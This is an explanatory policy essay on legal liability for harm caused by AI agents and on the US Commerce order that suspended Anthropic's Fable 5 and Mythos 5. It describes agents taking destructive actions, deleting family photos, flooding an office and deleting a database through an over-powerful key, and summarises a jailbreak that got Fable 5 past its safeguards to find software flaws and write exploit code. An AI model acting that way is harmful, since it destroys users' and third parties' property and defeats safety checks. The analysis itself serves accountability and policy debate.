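All these rules become harder to apply if several companies' agents work on the same task. Suppose the tidying agent finds another company's specialist agent in an online directory and immediately delegates the search for duplicate photographs to it. The specialist wrongly marks the family photographs as duplicates, and the tidying agent deletes them. The woman has never heard of the specialist's maker, and the builder may not have either.

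Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, argues that AB 316 and the AI Act both assume that a person authorises a particular system made by an identifiable developer. That assumption doesn't fit agents that interact without a human having chosen the combination. American rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer selected the parts, and rules that make an employer or principal liable for others require somebody to have authorised the act. Courts can divide damages among several wrongdoers, but they need a record of the messages between the agents, and most systems don't keep one.

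Her criticism of AB 316 is partly right. Each company loses the excuse that its own agent acted autonomously, but it can still blame the other company's agent, because the statute still allows evidence that others were at fault. The EU directive has a similar gap. It makes a builder liable for a defective component if the builder authorised or consented to its integration, but making integration technically possible does not count as consent. The builder could say it never approved this specialist. The woman would have to answer that an agent that hands her only copies to a stranger's software is itself defective, and she might well win.

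Srinivasan proposes three changes to the law. Every handoff between agents should leave a record of which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent should have a verifiable identity that links it to its developer, because even a perfect log is of little use if nobody can trace the agents in it. Finally, legislators should decide how to allocate the loss. She leaves three options open, which can lead to quite different results. Suppose the woman's loss is $2,000, the court finds the builder 60% at fault and the specialist's maker 40%, and the specialist's maker has gone out of business.

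| Rule | What the woman recovers |
|---|---|
| Each company is liable for the whole loss | $2,000 from the builder |
| Each company pays only its own share | $1,200 from the builder |
| The builder of the coordinating agent is presumed mainly responsible | Up to $2,000, unless the builder proves that the specialist was at fault |

The first rule protects victims best, and parts of existing law already use it. The EU directive makes manufacturers jointly liable for the same damage, and California does so for a victim's financial losses in most negligence cases. Dividing liability is therefore less of a problem than the missing evidence, and Srinivasan herself calls traceability the crux. Much of the technology for tracing agents' actions already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published standard ways to record what agents do and which tools they call. But Srinivasan finds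 no legal duty to use such technology.

That duty would reduce the woman's privacy, because a full record of the handoff would leave a description of her files, and perhaps copies of them, with a company she never chose. A log of file names, instructions and deletions would usually be enough to show which agent made the mistake, and legislators could require the companies to erase it after a fixed period.

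## Proposals to make the model's provider pay for harm

The joinery company that lost an $80,000 contract had no good claim against anyone under the law of California, the EU or England. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give people harmed by agents a stronger claim, usually against the company that trained the model. They differ mainly on whether the company that trained the model should pay for all the harm it causes, or only for harm the company carelessly failed to prevent.

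Some opponents of new AI rules also want providers to be liable. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that AI would be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Current law may not achieve that. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. The cases so far mostly support this. Cursor's customers had no contract with Anthropic for their use of its model, and American hacking law requires an intent that nobody at OpenAI seems to have had. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and fears that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." That is too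 strong for a case like Hugging Face's, since the company could still sue OpenAI for negligence.

Courts have also begun to consider whether companies other than the deployer can be liable. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The court allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed, on the theory that its tool acted as the employers' agent. This theory would be harder to extend to the provider of a general-purpose model, because Workday sells a product for one purpose.

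### Four ways to assign the loss

Under strict liability, the provider pays for harm however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a template bill for legislators, would apply this rule only to catastrophes caused by the most powerful models. One threshold is 100 deaths and another is $1 billion of property damage, in a single event or over twelve months. Deployers would be exempt, and a provider could not use a contract to make them cover its liability costs.

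Two drafts in Congress also favour strict liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

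These bills refer to developers, a term that can cover more companies than the provider. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a product, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. In the plumbing wholesaler's case, the builder would be a developer too.

Negligence makes the provider pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of this rule for companies that develop and release AI models. Its advantage is that courts can apply it to dangers legislators didn't foresee, by asking what a reasonable provider would have done. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply a similar rule to hacking, making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on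 what their models can do. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill includes criminal liability and also covers those who operate agents.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that ordinary tort law needs only a few refinements. One is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would have a large effect in American law, where manufacturers are strictly liable for such defects. A claim about a product's design, by contrast, usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Under the proposal, a provider would pay for errors caused by bad data even if it had been careful, but the victim would still have to find the bad data.

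A third approach puts liability first on the deployer, who chooses the task, grants the permissions and knows the most about what could go wrong. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill along these lines in 2025 for tools used by licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers. According to PYMNTS, developers would get immunity only if they published key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. The professional would then have enough information to decide whether to rely on the tool.

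Finally, the companies could share the loss according to their control over the agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts examine the log of exchanges between user and agent, find where the agent departed from the authorised task, and assign liability on that basis. Shares could also depend on how autonomous the agent was. The English taskforce leaned this way when it said that a developer's exposure grows with what its system can do without human input. But if the provider's share rose with autonomy, a deployer could reduce its own share by switching off approvals. It would be better to base the shares on who chose the level of autonomy, which would be the deployer if it disabled a safeguard and the provider if unattended operation was the default.

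### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal duty of care for AI companies. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps. The government could also block the release of some models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

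This duty would probably do little for the victims of ordinary accidents. The reported powers belong to the government, and Cruz said the negotiations were about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A victim might cite a breach of the duty as evidence of negligence, but whether a court could accept that depends on wording the senators had not published. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders to oppose replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set the safety standards.

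By the end of September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that the committee could take up the bill only in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on advanced AI, and the Cruz-Klobuchar draft was not among them. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

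### Who can prevent an accident most cheaply?

Suppose a property manager uses an agent to control the plumbing in an office block. Once in 100,000 runs, the agent leaves a valve open and floods the company downstairs, causing $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is therefore $5 a run.

The provider can halve the risk by spending $1 per run to have the model check its work. The property manager, the deployer, can also halve the risk by paying an employee $4 to review each run.

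| Precaution taken | Cost of precaution per run | Expected harm per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Provider's check | $1 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| Deployer's check | $4 | $2.50 | $6.50 |
| Both | $5 | $1.25 | $6.25 |

Only the provider's check is worth its cost. It costs $1 and prevents $2.50 of expected harm, while the deployer's check costs $4 and prevents at most $2.50. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, which here is the provider.

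In theory, a negligence rule leads to the same precaution. Under a test from a 1947 American case, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The provider would fail this test by skipping its check, and the property manager would pass. But the remaining $2.50 a run falls on the provider under strict liability and on the company downstairs under negligence.

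A court deciding a negligence claim must also know that the check existed, what it cost and how well it worked, and the provider holds most of that information. The Future of Life Institute argues for strict liability on this ground, saying that victims cannot prove facts they have no access to. A strictly liable provider can work out for itself which precautions are worth their cost, including ones that no court has heard of.

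### A deployer with only $50,000

Suppose instead that the law makes the property manager pay for every flood. If the manager can afford $500,000, the result may still be good. The manager would not buy its own $4 check, but it would pay the provider an extra $1 a run for a model that halves its losses. This works only if the manager can tell which model is safer and the provider offers a safer one.

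The result changes if the property manager has only $50,000 to lose. A court can order it to pay the full $500,000, but the company will go bankrupt before it pays that much.

| | Deployer can pay in full | Deployer has $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Its expected loss per run | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| What the provider's check saves it per run | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Would it pay $1 for the check? | Yes | No |
| Victim's unpaid loss after a flood | $0 | $450,000 |

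Nobody buys the check, so floods happen twice as often as they should, and the company downstairs bears nine-tenths of each loss. Many deployers are small businesses, so this is a good reason not to rely on deployers alone.

The AI LEAD Act would place liability on the developer first. A deployer sued over a system could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer had gone out of business, the victim could still sue the deployer.

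### What strict liability would do to prices

Suppose the provider charges $2 a run today. If it were strictly liable, it would spend $1 on the check and expect to pay $2.50 in damages, so it would need to charge $5.50. Under negligence it would still spend $1 on the check but would owe nothing for the floods that remain, so it would charge $3.

Some customers are much riskier than others. Suppose that, with the check in place, four in five runs come from low-risk customers and cause $0.50 of expected harm each. The rest come from high-risk customers and cause $10.50 each. The average is still $2.50:

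(0.8 × $0.50) + (0.2 × $10.50) = $2.50

| | Low-risk customer | High-risk customer |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Price based on each customer's risk | $3.50 | $13.50 |

With one price, low-risk customers pay $2 a run too much and subsidise the others. A charity that gets $4 of value from each run should use the agent, because the run costs only $3.50 including the harm, but it would stop at a price of $5.50. If all the low-risk customers left, the average expected harm would rise to $10.50 a run and the provider would have to charge $13.50.

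This loss of cheap access is a serious objection to strict liability. Herbosch also advises caution because some AI systems benefit people other than their users. A provider that pays for all the harm but cannot charge for all the benefits may offer too little of its service.

But under a negligence rule, the provider can charge $3 because the people downstairs already bear the flood costs that this price leaves out. A high-risk customer that gets $6 of value from each run would buy at $3, even though each run causes $10.50 of expected harm. It would also buy at $5.50, so only a price based on its own risk would stop it.

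Providers could set rough prices of this kind without learning much about their customers. A request usually lists the tools the model may use, so a provider could charge more for runs that can operate equipment or move money than for runs that can only search documents. But these lists don't show whether a valve the model can operate controls a garden sprinkler or a hospital's water supply. To set more accurate prices, the provider would have to know its customers and watch what they do.

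Strict liability could also push customers toward open-weight models. A customer who switched to one would avoid the extra $3.50 a run but would also lose the safety check. The Future of Life Institute proposes making developers who release such models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. This would work against an American company with assets, but it would be hard to collect damages from a developer abroad.

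### Uses that the provider cannot see

Providers can also object that they would be paying for other companies' decisions. Anthropic could not see where PocketOS had stored its key, and Railway could have made the deletion easy to reverse. If the deployer in the flood example could instead halve the risk for $1 and the provider for $4, the deployer should pay.

A supporter of strict liability can answer that it puts the cost of accidents on the company that can learn the most from them, without accusing that company of anything. A property manager may only ever see one flood, while the provider may have thousands of customers whose agents make the same mistake. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* reports that advocates hope liability will create a "race to the top" for safety, and concedes that they have a point.

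However, if the provider always pays, deployers have less reason to take even cheap precautions. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that developers are best placed to find and fix defects but should not be the only ones who answer for harm. Its example is a doctor who uses an AI tool knowing its error rate. The provider's payment should therefore be smaller if the deployer was careless.

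The bills in Congress define the deployer's fault quite narrowly. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes one of them, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026, as a move towards product liability. According to the Office of Senator Blackburn, a deployer could be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. PocketOS did neither, and was careless at most in leaving a powerful key in a file the agent could read. Under such a rule, the developer might therefore pay for a mistake that the deployer could easily have avoided.

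### Proving the cause

A victim suing for negligence normally has to show a probability above 50% that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. Even a strong case can fail this test. Suppose the provider skips its $1 check, which would have prevented half of all floods, and the office floods. There is a 50% chance that this flood would have happened anyway, so the victim narrowly loses. Every later victim loses in the same way, so the provider has no financial reason to buy the check.

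Herbosch compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Some American courts award such patients part of their damages for the lost chance of recovery. In the flood case, the victim would get half the loss, $250,000. Skipping the check would then cost the provider $2.50 a run in expected damages, so it would spend the $1 to run it.

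Strict liability avoids this difficulty, because the victim doesn't have to show what a careful provider would have achieved. She still has to show that the model caused the flood, though the cause might have been the builder's software or a faulty valve. The AI LEAD Act would help by letting a court infer a defect without proof of a specific one (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume a link between a company's proven fault and what its AI did, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for a European law on AI liability after incidents involving agents.

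### What insurers will cover

Insurance could solve the problem of deployers who cannot pay, because a company with $50,000 can still buy a policy that pays out $500,000. Businesses usually cover damage to other people's property with general liability insurance. But since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from these policies with standard wording from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts policies for many American insurers.

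The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar harms, and another applies to policies that cover products and completed work. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions. If the property manager's insurer adds the broadest exclusion, the company downstairs can again recover only $50,000.

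Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays if a system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The policy might not cover a flood caused by an agent leaving a valve open if the agent already did so once in 100,000 runs when it was assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests agents against its own safety standard and sells insurance alongside it.

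Insurers can price ordinary accidents if they know how often the accidents happen. Suppose 10,000 property managers each run the agent 2,000 times a year, and the provider has added its check. The agent would cause about 100 floods a year, costing $50 million in total, or $5,000 per customer. If the floods are independent of each other, most years would have between 80 and 120. An insurer charging each customer $6,500 a year could pay for 130 floods a year.

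If the provider then updated its model and the new version left valves open ten times as often, the insurer would face 1,000 floods and $500 million of claims, after collecting $65 million. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to thousands of losses at once. The exclusions therefore suggest that insurers fear simultaneous losses and lack good data, but are weak evidence that the average agent is dangerous.

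The poorest deployers would not want to buy voluntary insurance. A property manager with $50,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing a flood each year has an expected loss of only $500, so it would be irrational to pay $6,500 for a policy. Legislators could require insurance, as most countries do for cars, but this would raise the cost for small customers.

If the law made providers buy the insurance instead, each provider's insurer would carry the risk of a bad update to that provider's model. American law handles a similar problem with nuclear power by requiring reactor owners to buy private insurance and to share, up to a limit, the cost of any accident that exceeds their coverage. This gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. AI providers could share costs the same way, although victims would need another source of compensation for losses above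 the limit.

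## The US order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Liability rules and insurance mostly work after an accident, by deciding who pays. A government can also act before anyone is harmed, by stopping a provider from selling access to a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

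### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

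After the government learned of the Amazon report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence for any export or transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

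Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply with the letter. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a source close to the company who connects the 90 minutes to a phone call before the letter, in which officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and gave no details.

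| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposed the licence requirement | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted trusted organisations | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the requirement | No customers until the next day | The same US institutions |
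| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with more under discussion |

Lutnick's withdrawal of the export controls covered both models and did not replace the licence requirement with another legal restriction, according to the text quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). But his letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane says Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The commitments therefore work much like conditions, although nobody has published their detailed terms.

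Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead.

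### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Under export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and internet address, which suggest where the customer is but not their citizenship. To the provider, a Canadian engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa looks the same as her American colleagues. An American on holiday in Lisbon looks foreign, and the order seems to have covered him too, because it applied to exports to any destination as well as to foreign persons.

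To follow the order exactly, Anthropic would have needed each user's citizenship, proof of permanent residence for those with foreign passports, and current location. For a business customer, it would have needed the place of incorporation and the same details for every employee with access. Companies sell identity checks, but Anthropic could hardly have run them in one evening on the hundreds of millions of people it said the recall affected.

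Even an American bank that Anthropic knew well would have had to exclude its foreign staff before Anthropic could keep serving it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests in passing that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June exempted listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic then had to identify only about a hundred organisations, instead of checking each person's nationality.

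This solution is harder to apply to builders. Suppose an American builder sells an invoice-chasing agent to 1,000 firms with twelve employees each, and Anthropic receives all their requests under one access key. To keep using the model, the builder might have to check the citizenship of up to 12,000 people and block some of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that compliance could extend to any internal tool or autonomous agent that sends data to a controlled model, and to foreign employees who use the model indirectly.

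The order did not specify whose nationality matters when an agent works overnight. One person may have set the task, another may read the report in the morning, and a third may receive an email that the agent wrote. The simplest rule would be to check the people who can give the agent instructions, since somebody who only receives an email has no access to the model.

Builders also had to find out which of their products used the two models. Some software automatically picks the newest model, or switches to another one if the first is unavailable. Greenberg Traurig therefore advised companies to check their routing and fallback rules. A fallback keeps an agent running, but on a model the builder may not have tested for the task. If that agent then deletes a database, the builder can hardly blame the government's order, because the builder chose to give an untested model the same permissions.

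Customers' contracts were also poorly suited to the interruption. Spencer Fane notes that the suspension was longer than the outages providers typically cover with service credits, but shorter than those that may let a customer cancel. A builder that lost sales would also have faced the exclusions and caps that limited PocketOS's claims, and Anthropic could have argued that it was obeying the law.

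### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

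Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

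Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. The statute requires interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it.

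The government also has to show that Anthropic was exporting something. An export can take place inside the United States. If a company in Texas shows controlled designs to a French engineer, the law may treat this as an export to France, called a deemed export. But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on those computers.

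Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions in which BIS had considered remote computing. In 2009 BIS decided that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to produce controlled technology and sends it abroad. In 2011 it concluded that such a company therefore needs no deemed export licence for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it said that letting people use cloud software without downloading it is not an export of the software. The situation in the 2014 opinion is the closest to using an AI model through an API, and the opinion favours Anthropic's customers.

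The government can reply that these opinions answered questions about specific facts and that BIS never meant them to cover every kind of cloud service. Ordinary business software also doesn't find security flaws and write code to exploit them. But this difference explains why the government might want to control access to Fable 5 more than it shows that existing law allows it to.

A stronger argument for the government is that access lets a determined user obtain some of the technology through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A foreign laboratory that sends Fable 5 enough questions could reproduce part of its ability without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distillation.

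Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two objections. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. The second objection mainly helps foreigners inside the United States, because sending controlled object code abroad can still be an export. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it would justify volume limits or a ban on particular laboratories more easily than a rule that stops a Canadian lawyer from asking about one contract.

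The government could also treat a dangerous answer as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the rules define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for a cyberattack. The user plainly receives that information, so it has been released. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter named both models in full. To justify banning every answer, the government would have to claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

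Anthropic may have read the order too broadly. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, points out that the letter referred to sending or taking the model out of the country, and finds it unclear whether this covered remote use. But the second letter makes the narrow reading, that remote use was not covered, less convincing. In it, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were in place to let trusted partners "access" Mythos 5 and then lifted the licence requirement for them, so he evidently thought that access needed a licence. Anthropic also had good reason not to rely on the narrow reading, because criminal penalties were possible.

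### The Remote Access Security Act and Legion's lawsuit

Congress was already considering whether to extend export controls to remote access. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using the internet to rent advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement published while the order was in force, calls such rentals a dangerous loophole. The bill was still waiting in the Senate at that time.

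The House and Senate texts would have very different effects on AI models:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Service covered | Access over any network connection, which seems to include finished software | Rented computing infrastructure only |
| People covered | Any foreign person | People and organisations tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Could it support an order like the one on Fable 5? | Probably, if the secretary found a serious risk | Probably not |

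Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power today. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power an agency already has. Dave McCormick, one of the Senate sponsors, said outright that BIS has "no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on American chips remotely. If he is right about chips, which are clearly controlled items, the case for controlling access to Fable 5 under the same law is even weaker.

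A court might have settled the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, DC. Legion claimed that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, TechSpot reports. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion has employees in Canada and says it had a contractual right to use the model. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the order went beyond the export statute. It also argued that Fable 5's answers may be "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

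The government withdrew the order a week later, and no published ruling has followed. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is no order left to block. Legion could answer that Commerce has expressly kept the option to impose the same requirement again. Anthropic had the most to gain from a ruling but did not seek one, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company chose to cooperate instead. Cooperating was probably the quickest way to get its product back, but it left the government's legal theory untested in court.

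### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

In his letter, Lutnick gave the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as the reason for the order, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to use the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 through Fable 5. By this account, delay gave a hostile government more time to find the same method.

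Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known, and said that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

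The tests are good evidence that this particular jailbreak did not justify the order, because Chinese intelligence officers could have used Kimi to do the same thing. The tests are weaker evidence about what a better jailbreak might have revealed, which a government can fairly worry about when a model is three days old. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

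Restricting access by nationality was also an odd response to a jailbreak, which works equally well for an American criminal. A foreign intelligence service could get around the restriction with a front company or a stolen account. A new classifier finally dealt with the technique. Commerce may have chosen a licence requirement because it had no power under export law to order a specific repair.

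The government's motives are harder to judge. It had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. That looks like unequal treatment, but it does not prove retaliation, because officials had a specific report about Fable 5.

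### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown order, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Read literally, this clause does not conflict with Lutnick's letter, because it limits only what the executive order itself authorises, and Lutnick relied on an older statute.

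Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the two together work as a licensing system anyway. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. About two weeks later, the administration reportedly approved a broad release. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and might have agreed without any threat. But Kessler warned in his July testimony that BIS can restrict a model's distribution if its developer avoids the voluntary route, and that developers now know this. After that warning, a company would be unwise to treat a request to delay a release as optional.

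The think tank mainly worries about favouritism. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The think tank warns that, without public rules, a president could give one party's campaign organisation early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other party's. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually disagrees with the Center for American Progress about regulation, also objected to the order as a failure of the rule of law. Other governments have a similar problem. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and that the EU lost access within days.

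There are serious reasons to act without waiting for a statute. Models improve faster than Congress legislates, and officials cannot stop a dangerous release if they must first publish a rule and collect comments. Formal licensing could also protect the largest companies, which can most easily handle the paperwork. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Sacks kept licensing out of the executive order to avoid such "regulatory capture".

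But many critics of the June order also want the government to have an emergency power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with protection against arbitrary use, days before the order arrived. In August a group of senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about such models, but criticised the process it had used (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The disagreement is therefore mostly about what officials should have to prove and to whom.

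The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Congress would pass a law setting public criteria for restricting a model. CAISI would evaluate the model, and BIS could act only on CAISI's written finding. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it, and the company could appeal.

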